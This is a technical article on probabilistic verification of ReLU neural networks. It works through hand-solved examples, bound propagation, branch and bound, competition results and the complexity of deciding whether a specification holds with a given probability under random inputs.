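# Probabilistic verification of neural networks: deciding whether a specification holds with a given probability under an input distribution

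## What the question asks: a network, an input distribution, a half-space and a threshold

Probabilistic verification of neural networks means deciding whether a trained network's output meets a stated condition with at least a given probability when its input is random. The user gives a verifier, the program that decides this, the network, a probability distribution for the input, the set of acceptable outputs, and the minimum acceptable probability. The problem belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that seeks mathematical guarantees about how programs behave.

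Most work on verifying neural networks has a stricter requirement, that the condition hold for every input in some set. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, call this qualitative verification and the probabilistic kind quantitative, and describe the latter as comparatively underdeveloped. Much of the interest in quantitative verification comes from systems with noisy inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, test their method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and on a rocket lander's controller. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, also treat hiring and credit decisions, where the condition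 compares the approval rates of two groups.

### The network and its random input

A feedforward ReLU network alternates two operations. A linear layer turns a vector z into Wz + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the biases that training has settled. A ReLU layer (short for rectified linear unit) then applies max(0, z) to each number separately. The network begins and ends with a linear layer, so N linear layers have N − 1 ReLU layers between them:

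f = g_N ∘ ReLU ∘ g_(N−1) ∘ … ∘ ReLU ∘ g_1

The rightmost function, g_1, takes the input, and the leftmost, g_N, produces the output. A neuron's preactivation is the number that enters its ReLU. The ReLU replaces a negative preactivation with 0 and leaves any other unchanged.

Most of the methods depend on the network being piecewise linear. Once we know which preactivations are negative, every ReLU is either the constant 0 or the identity, so the whole network is a single linear function of the input. The input space therefore divides into regions with flat sides, and the network is linear on each of them. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, build their framework on this property and point out that it still holds with convolutional layers, max pooling, and batch normalisation at test time. Networks with smooth activation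 functions such as tanh are not piecewise linear.

The input X is a random vector with n components. The most common choice for its distribution is a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The network itself is deterministic: the same x always gives the same output, and all the randomness in f(X) comes from X. (In a Bayesian neural network the weights are random too. Boetius and colleagues leave that problem aside, because a network usually has far more weights than inputs and the random vector becomes much larger.)

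Many of the methods need a bounded region, but a Gaussian gives some probability to arbitrarily large inputs. The usual remedy is to cut off the tails. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, work inside a region that contains X with probability 1 − δ, for a small δ. Li and colleagues start from a bounded region with, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability. Inputs outside the region can change the probability in question by at most the probability that X falls there. The formal problem takes the distribution as given, whether or not it resembles the inputs the network will receive in use.

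### Folding the half-space into the network

Write Y for the specification, the set of outputs that count as acceptable, and η for the threshold. The statement to decide is

P(f(X) ∈ Y) ≥ η.

Wang and Tsiotras take Y to be a half-space, the set of all output vectors y with c·y + d > 0 for a fixed vector c and number d. Y is everything on one side of a line when the network has two outputs, of a plane when it has three, and of the higher-dimensional equivalent when it has more.

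A half-space is convenient because the expression c·y + d is itself linear, so it can merge with the last layer of the network. Let z be the vector that leaves the last ReLU layer, so that y = Wz + b. Then

c·y + d = c·(Wz + b) + d = (Wᵀc)·z + (c·b + d).

The right-hand side is again a linear layer applied to z. It has a single output, with weights Wᵀc and bias c·b + d. Replacing the old last layer by this one gives a network with the same hidden layers and one number at the end. That number is positive exactly when the original output lies in the half-space. If f now stands for the new, scalar network, the statement becomes

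P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η.

Bunel and colleagues do the same by appending a linear layer with one output, which can be multiplied together with the linear layer before it to give a single layer. This step is exact, so it doesn't change any probability.

Folding also preserves the relationship between outputs, which a verifier loses if it bounds each output separately. Suppose two outputs are y1 = s + 1 and y2 = s, where s depends on the input and ranges from −10 to 10. Bounding them separately puts y1 between −9 and 11 and y2 between −10 and 10. These ranges overlap, so they do not determine which output is larger. In the folded network, s cancels, and f = y1 − y2 is the constant 1.

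### The two-neuron example

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the statement concrete. Its input is one number x, and X follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The first layer has weights 1 and 2 and biases 0 and −2, so the two preactivations are x and 2x − 2. The outputs are

y1 = 2 and y2 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 2).

The specification is that y1 exceed y2, which means c = (1, −1) and d = 0. In matrix form the last layer has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the biases 2 and 0. Folding gives the weights Wᵀc = (−1, −1) and the bias c·b + d = 2, hence

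f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2).

| Inputs | Preactivations | f(x) | Probability of the region | Part of it where f > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | both negative | 2 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 0 ≤ x < 1 | only 2x − 2 negative | 2 − x | 0.3413 | 0.3413 |
| x ≥ 1 | neither negative | 4 − 3x | 0.1587 | 0.0674 |

Two neurons allow four combinations of signs, but one of them never occurs, because 2x − 2 ≥ 0 forces x ≥ 1 and so rules out a negative x. On the last region f is positive as long as 4 − 3x > 0. So f(x) > 0 exactly when x < 4/3, and

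P(f(X) > 0) = Φ(4/3) ≈ 0.909,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The statement is true at η = 0.90 and false at η = 0.95. The demand that f be positive for every x fails outright, since f(2) = −2.

Listing the regions works here because there are only three and they lie on a line. With h hidden neurons there are up to 2^h sign patterns, and each region is a polyhedron in n dimensions whose probability under a Gaussian has no simple formula in general. The problem is also hard for other procedures. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs at which a network violates its specification is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every other problem in the class #P. The proof builds on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether even one such input exists is NP-complete. Their construction translates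 a logical formula into a network whose violating inputs match the formula's satisfying assignments one to one, so counting the violations also counts the satisfying assignments. Under a uniform distribution, a count of inputs gives a probability, and Boetius and colleagues conclude that probabilistic verification is #P-hard. A method that solved every instance in polynomial time would therefore imply P = NP. They also note that this leaves open which instances can be solved in practice.

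### A noisy image, and more than one condition

The standard instance is an image classifier under noise. A classifier with ten labels outputs one score per label and assigns the label with the highest score. Take an image x0 that the classifier labels correctly, with true label t, and let X be x0 plus Gaussian noise with mean zero. Choose one other label a, the attacking label. Let e_t be the vector with a 1 in position t and 0 elsewhere, define e_a likewise, and set c = e_t − e_a and d = 0. Then c·y = y_t − y_a, the margin by which the true label's score exceeds the attacking label's. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) already put the problem in this form, as the probability that such a margin is positive. Folding then means subtracting row a of the last weight matrix from row t, and doing the same with the biases.

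Wang and Tsiotras ran their experiments on images from MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each). For each network they drew 30 correctly classified training images at random and picked a random attacking label for each image. They scaled the noise so that 99.7% of it falls within a ball of radius 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, and set η = 0.95.

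A positive verdict on such an instance establishes only that noise seldom lifts label a above t. Any of the other eight labels could still overtake t. The classifier is right only when all nine margins are positive at once, so specifying correctness takes nine half-spaces.

Several half-spaces still fit the scalar form. All the numbers in a list are positive exactly when the smallest is, and a ReLU can compute the smaller of two numbers:

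min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If a is larger than b, the ReLU returns a − b and the result is b. Otherwise it returns 0 and the result is a. The a outside the ReLU also has to pass through the ReLU layer unchanged. Writing a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) does this with two extra neurons. If l is a known lower bound on a, one neuron is enough, since ReLU(a − l) + l = a. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gives the corresponding formula for the larger of two numbers, which can be used for specifications that require at least one of several conditions. A ten-label classifier has nine margins, and eight pairwise minima in four additional ReLU layers reduce them to one number that is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

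The nine margins could instead be checked separately. This loses nothing if the condition must hold for every input, but it loses information if the condition only has to hold with a given probability, because the nine separate probabilities don't show how often failures coincide. The safe assumption is that they never coincide, so the failure probabilities add up. To guarantee 0.95 overall, with the allowed failure probability split equally among the nine labels, each margin would have to be positive with probability at least 0.9944. Building the minimum into the network avoids this loss but makes the network deeper and so harder to analyse.

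Li and colleagues write the specification as Cy ≥ a, with one row of C for each half-space, so they allow equality. For most networks and distributions, choosing ≥ instead of > does not change the probability, but it can when a ReLU network is constant over a whole region. If f(x) = ReLU(x) and X is standard normal, then P(f(X) > 0) is 0.5 while P(f(X) ≥ 0) is 1. Boetius and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption when they prove that their method always finishes. Their problem statement is more general, since the condition may involve the input as well as the output, and the final inequality may combine several probabilities, as a fairness ratio does. The statement P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η is the special case with one probability p and the inequality p − η ≥ 0, apart from the difference between > and ≥.

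### Sound and complete

Li and colleagues drop the threshold and look for guaranteed bounds L and U with L ≤ P(f(X) > 0) ≤ U. These bounds can still settle the threshold question. If L ≥ η, the statement is true, and if U < η, it is false. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide. In the two-neuron example, bounds of 0.85 and 0.93 would confirm the statement at η = 0.80 and refute it at η = 0.95. At η = 0.90, the verifier would have to tighten the bounds or stop without an answer.

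Roughly, a verification method is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict and complete if it always reaches a verdict. The exact definitions differ, which affects how one reads published results.

Wang and Tsiotras define soundness and completeness only in terms of the verdict TRUE. A method is sound if the statement is true whenever the method returns TRUE, and complete if it returns TRUE whenever the statement is true. A program that returned FALSE on every problem would therefore count as sound.

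Boetius and colleagues define soundness and completeness for conditions that must hold on every input, then extend the definitions to probabilistic statements. A sound method produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete method produces one or the other for any network in finite time. A single input that violates the condition does not refute a probabilistic statement, so the counterpart of a counterexample is a proof that the probability is below η.

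An experiment by Wang and Tsiotras shows how much the definitions can differ. They generated 30 small random networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, and used a precise sampling estimate as the truth. The statement was true for 24 of the networks and false for 6. An earlier method by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, which uses semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation), returned FALSE for all 30. Wang and Tsiotras say this does not make the method unsound, which is correct under their definition, although their printed reason swaps TRUE and FALSE. Under the two-sided definition, the 24 wrong refutations would make it unsound. A user who takes FALSE as evidence that the network is unsafe, rather than as "no proof found", will be misled.

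The disagreement disappears for methods that are complete and always stop. Such a method returns TRUE on every true statement, so it returns FALSE only on false ones. Wang and Tsiotras's BaB-prob is such a method in theory. It returns FALSE only once its upper bound on the probability has dropped below η, and they prove that it stops in finite time. The choice of definition therefore matters mostly for fast, incomplete methods, where one has to know whether FALSE means that the statement is false or that the method could not decide.

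Completeness can also depend on the threshold. If η in the two-neuron example were exactly Φ(4/3), the statement would be true, but a method whose lower bound approaches Φ(4/3) without reaching it would run forever. Boetius and colleagues prove completeness assuming that the probability does not equal the threshold. They consider this a mild restriction because a user can always tighten the requirement slightly.

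### The probability, the threshold and the confidence

Probabilistic verification involves three numbers between 0 and 1, which are often all close to 1 and easy to confuse. The probability P(f(X) > 0) depends only on the network and the input distribution, and is 0.909 in the two-neuron example. The user chooses the threshold η that this probability must meet. Confidence applies only to methods that use sampling, and is the probability, over the random samples, that a statistical claim is correct.

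Suppose someone runs the two-neuron network on 10,000 random inputs and finds f positive for 9,088 of them. An inequality used in *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024) puts the true probability within 0.014 of the observed share, with 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the sampling procedure is, not how often f is positive: the procedure would produce a correct range in at least 95 of 100 repetitions on average. The experiment does not show whether the probability meets the threshold η = 0.90, because the range extends down to 0.895. A larger sample would narrow the range without changing the true probability. With 100,000 inputs and the same share, the margin of error at the same confidence falls to 0.0043, and the lower end of the range rises to about 0.9045, which is above the threshold.

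The symbols add to the confusion. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) write θ for the threshold but use η for a tolerance above it. Their tool, PROVERO, checks whether a property holds for at most a share θ of the inputs. In their main application the property is a misclassification, so a requirement of 95% correct outputs corresponds to θ = 0.05. They call the tool sound if it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ when the share is at most θ, and "No" with at least that probability when the share exceeds θ + η. Between θ and θ + η either answer is acceptable. A tool that is sound in this sense can still occasionally give a wrong verdict, so Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" to distinguish them from methods that give certain proofs.

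| Work | Required probability | Confidence | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Tsiotras | η | above 1 − 10⁻⁴ in nearly all runs | none |
| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues | 1 − Δ | 1 − β | ε |
| Baluta and colleagues | θ, as an upper limit | 1 − δ | η |
| Weng and colleagues | "confidence level" | none | none |

The entry for Weng and colleagues is an example of this mix-up. They report large improvements over worst-case certificates "with a confidence level of 99.99%". But their theorem uses a formula, not samples, to compute a lower bound on the probability of a positive margin, so the bound has no statistical confidence level. The 99.99% appears to be the guaranteed probability itself, which is the role of η. Wang and Tsiotras use "confidence" in another sense in their experiments, where a "99.7%-confidence ball" is the region that contains 99.7% of the noise.

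## The case for checking every input, and how the probabilistic question differs

Most neural network verifiers answer a question with no probabilities in it. The user supplies a network and a set D of inputs, and the verifier decides whether

f(x) > 0 for every x in D,

where f is again the scalar network with the half-space folded in. D is usually a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input number. For image classifiers the usual property is local robustness. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define it as the requirement that a classifier give the label of a reference image to every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small ε. A verifier returns true, or it returns false together with a counterexample, an input in D at which the specification fails.

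In the two-neuron example, f(x) is positive exactly when x < 4/3. The worst-case statement is therefore true on D = [−3, 1.3] and false on D = [−3, 3].

### Why a user might need every input

The strongest reason to check every input is that an attacker may choose the input. A classifier can be right on almost every noisy version of an image and still fail on one. Random noise might produce that version only once in a billion draws, but an attacker with access to the network can find it by following the gradient. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give deliberate attacks as one of the motives for formal verification. They add that testing and simulated attacks are no substitute, because each run covers a single input and no number of runs exhausts D. A verifier can check all of D by dividing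 it into finitely many subproblems and settling each one.

A worst-case statement also needs no input distribution. Choosing D requires judging which inputs matter, but not how often each one occurs. Once the statement is proved on D, it holds under every distribution confined to D, including one that drifts after deployment. It also holds however many times the network runs. A controller with a worst-case proof has no failures as long as its inputs stay in D, whereas one that runs ten times a second and fails on a random input with probability 0.0001 has 3.6 failures an hour on average.

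Finally, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. The rules of the field's annual competition depend on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof lies with the one that reports a violation. The organisers run its counterexample through the network in a fixed software environment. The counterexample overrides another tool's proof only if the input lies in D and the output violates the specification, both without any numerical tolerance. Developers can also add the counterexample to the training data.

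A verdict of true is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having tools output proofs of such verdicts.

### Linear bound propagation

Because a verifier cannot evaluate f at every point of D, it constructs a linear function that stays below f throughout D and minimises that function over D. This technique, called linear bound propagation, approximates only the ReLUs, since the other layers are already linear.

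Suppose a neuron's preactivation z lies between l and u for every x in D. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Both cases are linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the graph of the ReLU has a bend at 0. Since max(0, z) is convex, its graph lies on or below the chord between its end points (l, 0) and (u, u). This chord is 0 at z = l and has slope u/(u − l), so

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for l ≤ z ≤ u.

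From below, any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

αz ≤ max(0, z).

For positive z this holds because αz ≤ z, and for negative z because αz ≤ 0. The chord is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). Narrowing the interval [l, u] shrinks the gap, which is why splitting a problem into parts gives better bounds.

The limits l and u have to come first. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the usual order of work. Interval arithmetic pushes the limits on the input forward through the layers and gives rough limits for every preactivation. The verifier then tightens these by treating preactivations as if they were outputs. For the final bound it works backwards from f. To bound f from below, it replaces a ReLU that has a negative coefficient by its upper chord, and one that has a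 positive coefficient by its lower line. It then substitutes the linear layer in front, which is exact, and continues until only x remains. The result has the form

f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in D.

On a box with centre x0 and half-width ε in each coordinate, the minimum of the right-hand side is a·x0 + b − ε(|a1| + … + |an|). If this number is positive, the verifier has proved the statement.

Take the two-neuron example on D = [−3, 1.3]. The preactivation x lies in [−3, 1.3] and 2x − 2 lies in [−8, 0.6], so both neurons are unstable. Both enter f with the coefficient −1 and therefore get their chords:

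ReLU(x) ≤ 1.3(x + 3)/4.3 and ReLU(2x − 2) ≤ 0.6(x + 3)/4.3.

Hence f(x) ≥ 2 − 1.9(x + 3)/4.3. The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1.3, where it equals 0.1, so f is positive on all of D. The bound is exact at that point because the chords meet the ReLUs at the ends of their intervals.

Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, but the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. The α-CROWN method adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to raise the bound. It can stop at any time without risking a wrong proof, apart from the floating-point rounding that LeCates and Wu mention.

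### Branch and bound

A negative lower bound proves nothing by itself. The linear function may fall below zero where f does not, which Zhang and colleagues call a false alarm. A variant of the two-neuron example shows how this happens. Keep the hidden neurons, but change the sign of the second output weight and lower the bias to 1.2:

h(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 2), with D = [−2, 2].

This function is never less than 0.2, the value it takes at x = 1. The chord for the first neuron is (x + 2)/2 and the lower line for the second is α(2x − 2), which gives

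h(x) ≥ 0.2 − 2α + (2α − 0.5)x.

The minimum over D is −0.8 with α = 0 and −4.8 with α = 1. The best slope, α = 1/4, gives −0.3, so no choice of α proves that h is positive.

We now split the problem on the sign of the first preactivation, x. If x < 0, both ReLUs return 0 and h is 1.2. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x, and the lower bound becomes 1.2 − x + α(2x − 2). With α = 1/2, this is 0.2 for every x. Both parts have positive lower bounds, so h is positive on D. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound for the second part would be −0.8, and we would need another split, on the sign of 2x − 2.

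Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and computes a lower bound for one of them. A positive bound closes the subproblem. Otherwise the verifier checks whether the input that minimises the bound is a counterexample, and if not, it splits the subproblem again. In a worked example by Zhang and colleagues, the original problem has a bound of −2.1. After two rounds of splitting, two of the four subproblems have positive bounds and another contains an input that violates the specification, so the search ends without examining the rest.

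The verifier can also discard combinations of signs that no input produces, such as x < 0 together with 2x − 2 ≥ 0. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store these combinations and reuse them across a series of related questions about one network, which makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

Neuron splitting must end because there are finitely many neurons. Once all the signs are fixed, f is linear on what remains of D, and a linear program can decide exactly whether the specification holds there. In the worst case, the number of subproblems is exponential in the number of unstable neurons. Input splitting instead cuts D into smaller boxes, which narrows the preactivation intervals. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

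A split usually improves the bound, but α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition, optimises the slopes again after each split and can end up with a worse bound. Ren and colleagues tested it on five networks and found that the bound fell in at most 3.4% of the steps from a problem to its subproblem.

On the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools all run linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. They also entered a deliberately simple program, SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples by gradient search and then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The comparison isn't quite fair, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but it suggests that violations are often easy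 to find and that the more complex methods matter mostly for proofs.

These figures don't give a success rate for networks in general, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems and the time limits, and many of the networks are small. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Eight of the thirteen tools also gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, which can happen even with a sound algorithm if the implementation has a bug. α,β-CROWN had one such failure and Agate had 955, which Agate's developer attributes in part to a late bug.

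### From every input to most inputs

In the two-neuron example, f(2) = −2, which refutes the worst-case statement on [−3, 3]. The probabilistic claim at η = 0.90 is still true, because the violating inputs have a total probability of 0.091. To refute a probabilistic claim, a verifier has to find violations whose combined probability exceeds 1 − η.

A yes-or-no verdict therefore leaves out differences that may matter. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* examines a property that 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate, so a worst-case verifier gives the same answer for all 34. A randomised method estimated, with at least 99% confidence, that the violating share of the input box was between 2.35% and 5.22% for one of these networks and between 0.10% and 2.61% for another. For the first network, the estimate took four hours and an exact count had not finished after 24, whereas α,β-CROWN found a counterexample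 in about eight seconds.

A worst-case proof can establish a probabilistic claim. If f is positive on D and P(X ∈ D) ≥ η, then

P(f(X) > 0) ≥ P(X ∈ D) ≥ η.

The interval [−3, 1.3] has probability 0.902 under the standard normal distribution, so the calculation with the two chords already proves the claim at η = 0.90. The converse fails because a high probability of success does not guarantee success on a particular input, as x = 2 shows.

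The implication is useful only if the user picks a good D. Users often search for the largest safe neighbourhood of a reference input. Around 0, this is the interval between −4/3 and 4/3, which has probability only 0.818. A lopsided interval works here, but with more inputs there may be no suitable box. Let X have two independent standard normal components and let f(x) = 2 − x1 − x2. The probability that f is positive is 0.921. A box on which f is positive must have upper limits that add up to at most 2, and the best choice, 1 for each, has probability only 0.708. The claim at η = 0.90 is therefore true, but no worst-case proof on a single box can establish it.

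The loss grows with the number of inputs. For an image with 784 pixels and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each, a box centred on the image has to extend about 4σ in every direction to contain 95% of the noise. Suppose the classifier's margin is a linear function of the pixels with weights of 1 or −1, and equals m on the clean image. The margin falls by about 3,130σ at the worst corner of the box, so a proof on the box requires m to be larger than that. The probabilistic claim at η = 0.95 requires only about 46σ, because the independent errors mostly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of 28σ. Replacing the box with a ball of the same probability reduces 3,130σ to about 816σ, which is still far more than the probabilistic claim requires. The excess comes from requiring the proof to cover combinations of noise that almost never occur, not from using linear bounds,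 which can also bound the probability directly.

Even at η = 1, the two questions differ slightly. Suppose X has a density that is positive on a box D and zero outside it, and f is continuous. If f were negative at some point of D, it would also be negative on a set of positive probability near that point. So P(f(X) > 0) = 1 implies f(x) ≥ 0 throughout D, but not f(x) > 0. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, is 0 at x = 0 and positive everywhere else. On D = [−1, 1], it satisfies the probabilistic claim at η = 1 but fails the worst-case one.

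Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the worst-case version of the problem would require f to be positive on the whole input space. A classifier that scores the attacking label higher on any input would fail. Boetius and colleagues therefore define the worst-case problem on a bounded box but allow an unbounded box in the probabilistic problem. A proof that cuts off the distribution's tails must count every input in them as a violation.

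A worst-case verifier can discard a region once it has proved f positive there, but a probabilistic verifier must also compute the region's probability and add it to a running total. It can stop after finding a region where f is negative throughout only if such regions now have a combined probability above 1 − η. In the two-neuron example, the regions x < 0 and 0 ≤ x < 1 together contribute 0.841, so a proof at η = 0.90 needs another 0.059 from the region x ≥ 1, where f changes sign.

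This can also make the probabilistic question easier. A worst-case proof has to resolve every subproblem, including the hard ones where f is barely positive, whereas a probabilistic proof can leave some unresolved as long as the regions where it proves the specification have a total probability of at least η. At η = 0.50, proving the specification for x < 0 is enough.

### Finding one violation and counting them all

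The two questions also differ in computational complexity. Deciding whether D contains a violation is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues stated in 2017. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate but had not shown that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the choice of linear piece for each neuron. Fixing these choices makes the network linear, so a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether a violation consistent with those choices exists. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

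Strictly speaking, "f is positive on all of D" is the negation of "D contains a violation", so it belongs to the complementary class, co-NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists verifying such properties for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. A violation has a short certificate, but nobody knows of one that always exists when the property holds, which matches the competition's experience with checking verdicts.

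Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the corresponding result for the "every input" form to any input region that contains an open set, so choosing a more convenient shape than a box does not avoid the hardness.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which a little noise would destroy. The paper builds one-hidden-layer networks from logical formulas and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias. For a formula with m clauses, the correct verdict stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). An exact verifier with polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks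 would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider impossible. The theorem concerns networks designed to be hard to verify, so it does not imply that trained networks usually are.

The #P-hardness of probabilistic verification rests on a translation of logical formulas into networks, which is short enough to carry out. A 3-CNF formula joins clauses by "and", where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". An example with two clauses is

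(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and turn each clause into a neuron:

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
y2 = 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, y1 is 0 only if all three are 0, and y2 is 0 only if a = b = 1 and c = 0. Each is 1 otherwise. The network f = 3/2 − y1 − y2 is therefore negative exactly when both clauses are true. Six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, and these six violate the specification f > 0. With m clauses, the constant 3/2 becomes m − 1/2.

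Counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-complete. If the formula has n variables and k satisfying assignments, and X is equally likely to be any of the 2^n inputs, then

P(f(X) > 0) = 1 − k/2^n.

In the example this is 1/4. A program that only compared the probability with a threshold η could still find k in at most n + 1 comparisons, by choosing η to halve the range of possible values each time. Answering the threshold question is therefore not much easier than computing the probability.

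Nor does the difficulty come from restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. Let X be uniform on the cube [0, 1]^n, and replace each input x by

ReLU(K(x − 1/2) + 1/2) − ReLU(K(x − 1/2) − 1/2).

This expression rounds x to 0 or 1, except in a band of width 1/K around 1/2. The probability that any of the n inputs falls in its band is at most n/K. Setting K = n·2^(n+2) makes this bound a quarter of the 2^(−n) that a single assignment contributes, so the probability still determines k. K is huge, but it has only slightly more than n binary digits, and the network stays small. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the #P-hardness to networks that process a sequence, since a sequence of length one is an ordinary input.

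The probabilistic question can be hard even when the worst-case question is easy. One example is the network f(x) = b − w·x, which has no ReLUs and whose weights are positive integers. If each input is 0 or 1, the largest value of w·x is the sum of the weights, so comparing that sum with b answers the worst-case question. Under a uniform distribution on these inputs, the probabilistic question requires counting those with w·x < b. This is the same as counting the ways to pack a knapsack below a weight limit, which is #P-complete. The difficulty also depends on the distribution. If X is Gaussian instead, w·X is normal, and a standard formula gives the probability that w·X < b.

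None of these results shows that verification must take exponential time. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the worst-case question depends on whether P equals NP, which remains open.

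## Provable probability bounds from a single relaxation of the network

Computing P(f(X) > 0) exactly is #P-hard, so a verifier that has to be fast usually computes lower and upper bounds instead. Boetius and colleagues want these bounds to hold with certainty. For high-risk uses such as medicine, education and autonomous flight, they prefer such bounds to confidence intervals, which can miss the true probability because of an unlucky sample. They acknowledge that methods that give up certainty gain efficiency.

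The early analytical methods, published between 2018 and 2022, relax or approximate the network once and compute their answer from the result, without sampling or dividing the problem into parts.

### From two linear functions to two probabilities

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, reuses the linear functions that a worst-case verifier computes anyway. Suppose bound propagation over a region D gives

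a·x + b ≤ f(x) ≤ a′·x + b′ for every x in D,

and X always lies in D. Wherever a·x + b is positive, f is positive too, so the inputs with a·x + b > 0 are a subset of those with f(x) > 0. The same argument works for the upper function. Hence

P(a·X + b > 0) ≤ P(f(X) > 0) ≤ P(a′·X + b′ > 0).

The two outer probabilities involve only a weighted sum of the inputs. If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then a·X + b is normal with mean a·μ + b and variance aᵀΣa, so the lower bound equals

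Φ((a·μ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)).

The upper bound has the same form with a′ and b′. Σ can be any covariance matrix, so the noise on neighbouring pixels may be correlated.

For inputs that are independent but not Gaussian, one can compute the distribution of the sum by convolution, which is practical only for a few inputs. For many inputs, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean. If each input varies symmetrically within ε of its mean, and m = a·μ + b is positive, then

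P(f(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−m²/(2ε²‖a‖²)),

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose f is linear in 784 pixels, with weights of 1 or −1. A worst-case proof needs m to exceed 784ε, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 120ε to guarantee a probability of 0.9999.

The gain is smaller on real networks because the linear functions get looser as the region grows. Weng and colleagues measured the largest noise radius they could certify, averaged over ten images. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, lowering the required probability from 1 to 0.9999 raised the radius by 76%, from 0.0316 to 0.0556. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the increase was 11%. The only extra computation is a short binary search.

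The preprint describes the noise in these runs as limited to the worst-case radius, but noise that small cannot change the label. The larger radii are meaningful only if the noise extends to them, as the theorem assumes.

### The two-neuron example on [−3, 3]

In the two-neuron example, x lies in [−3, 3] and 2x − 2 lies in [−8, 4], so both neurons are unstable. The chords are (x + 3)/2 and 2(x + 3)/3, and subtracting them from 2 gives

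f(x) ≥ −1.5 − (7/6)x.

For the upper function, each ReLU needs a line below it. With slope 0 for both, f(x) ≤ 2. The lower function is positive for x < −9/7 and the upper one everywhere, so

0.099 ≤ P(f(X) > 0) ≤ 1.

The true value is 0.909. These bounds neither confirm the statement at η = 0.90 nor refute it at η = 0.95.

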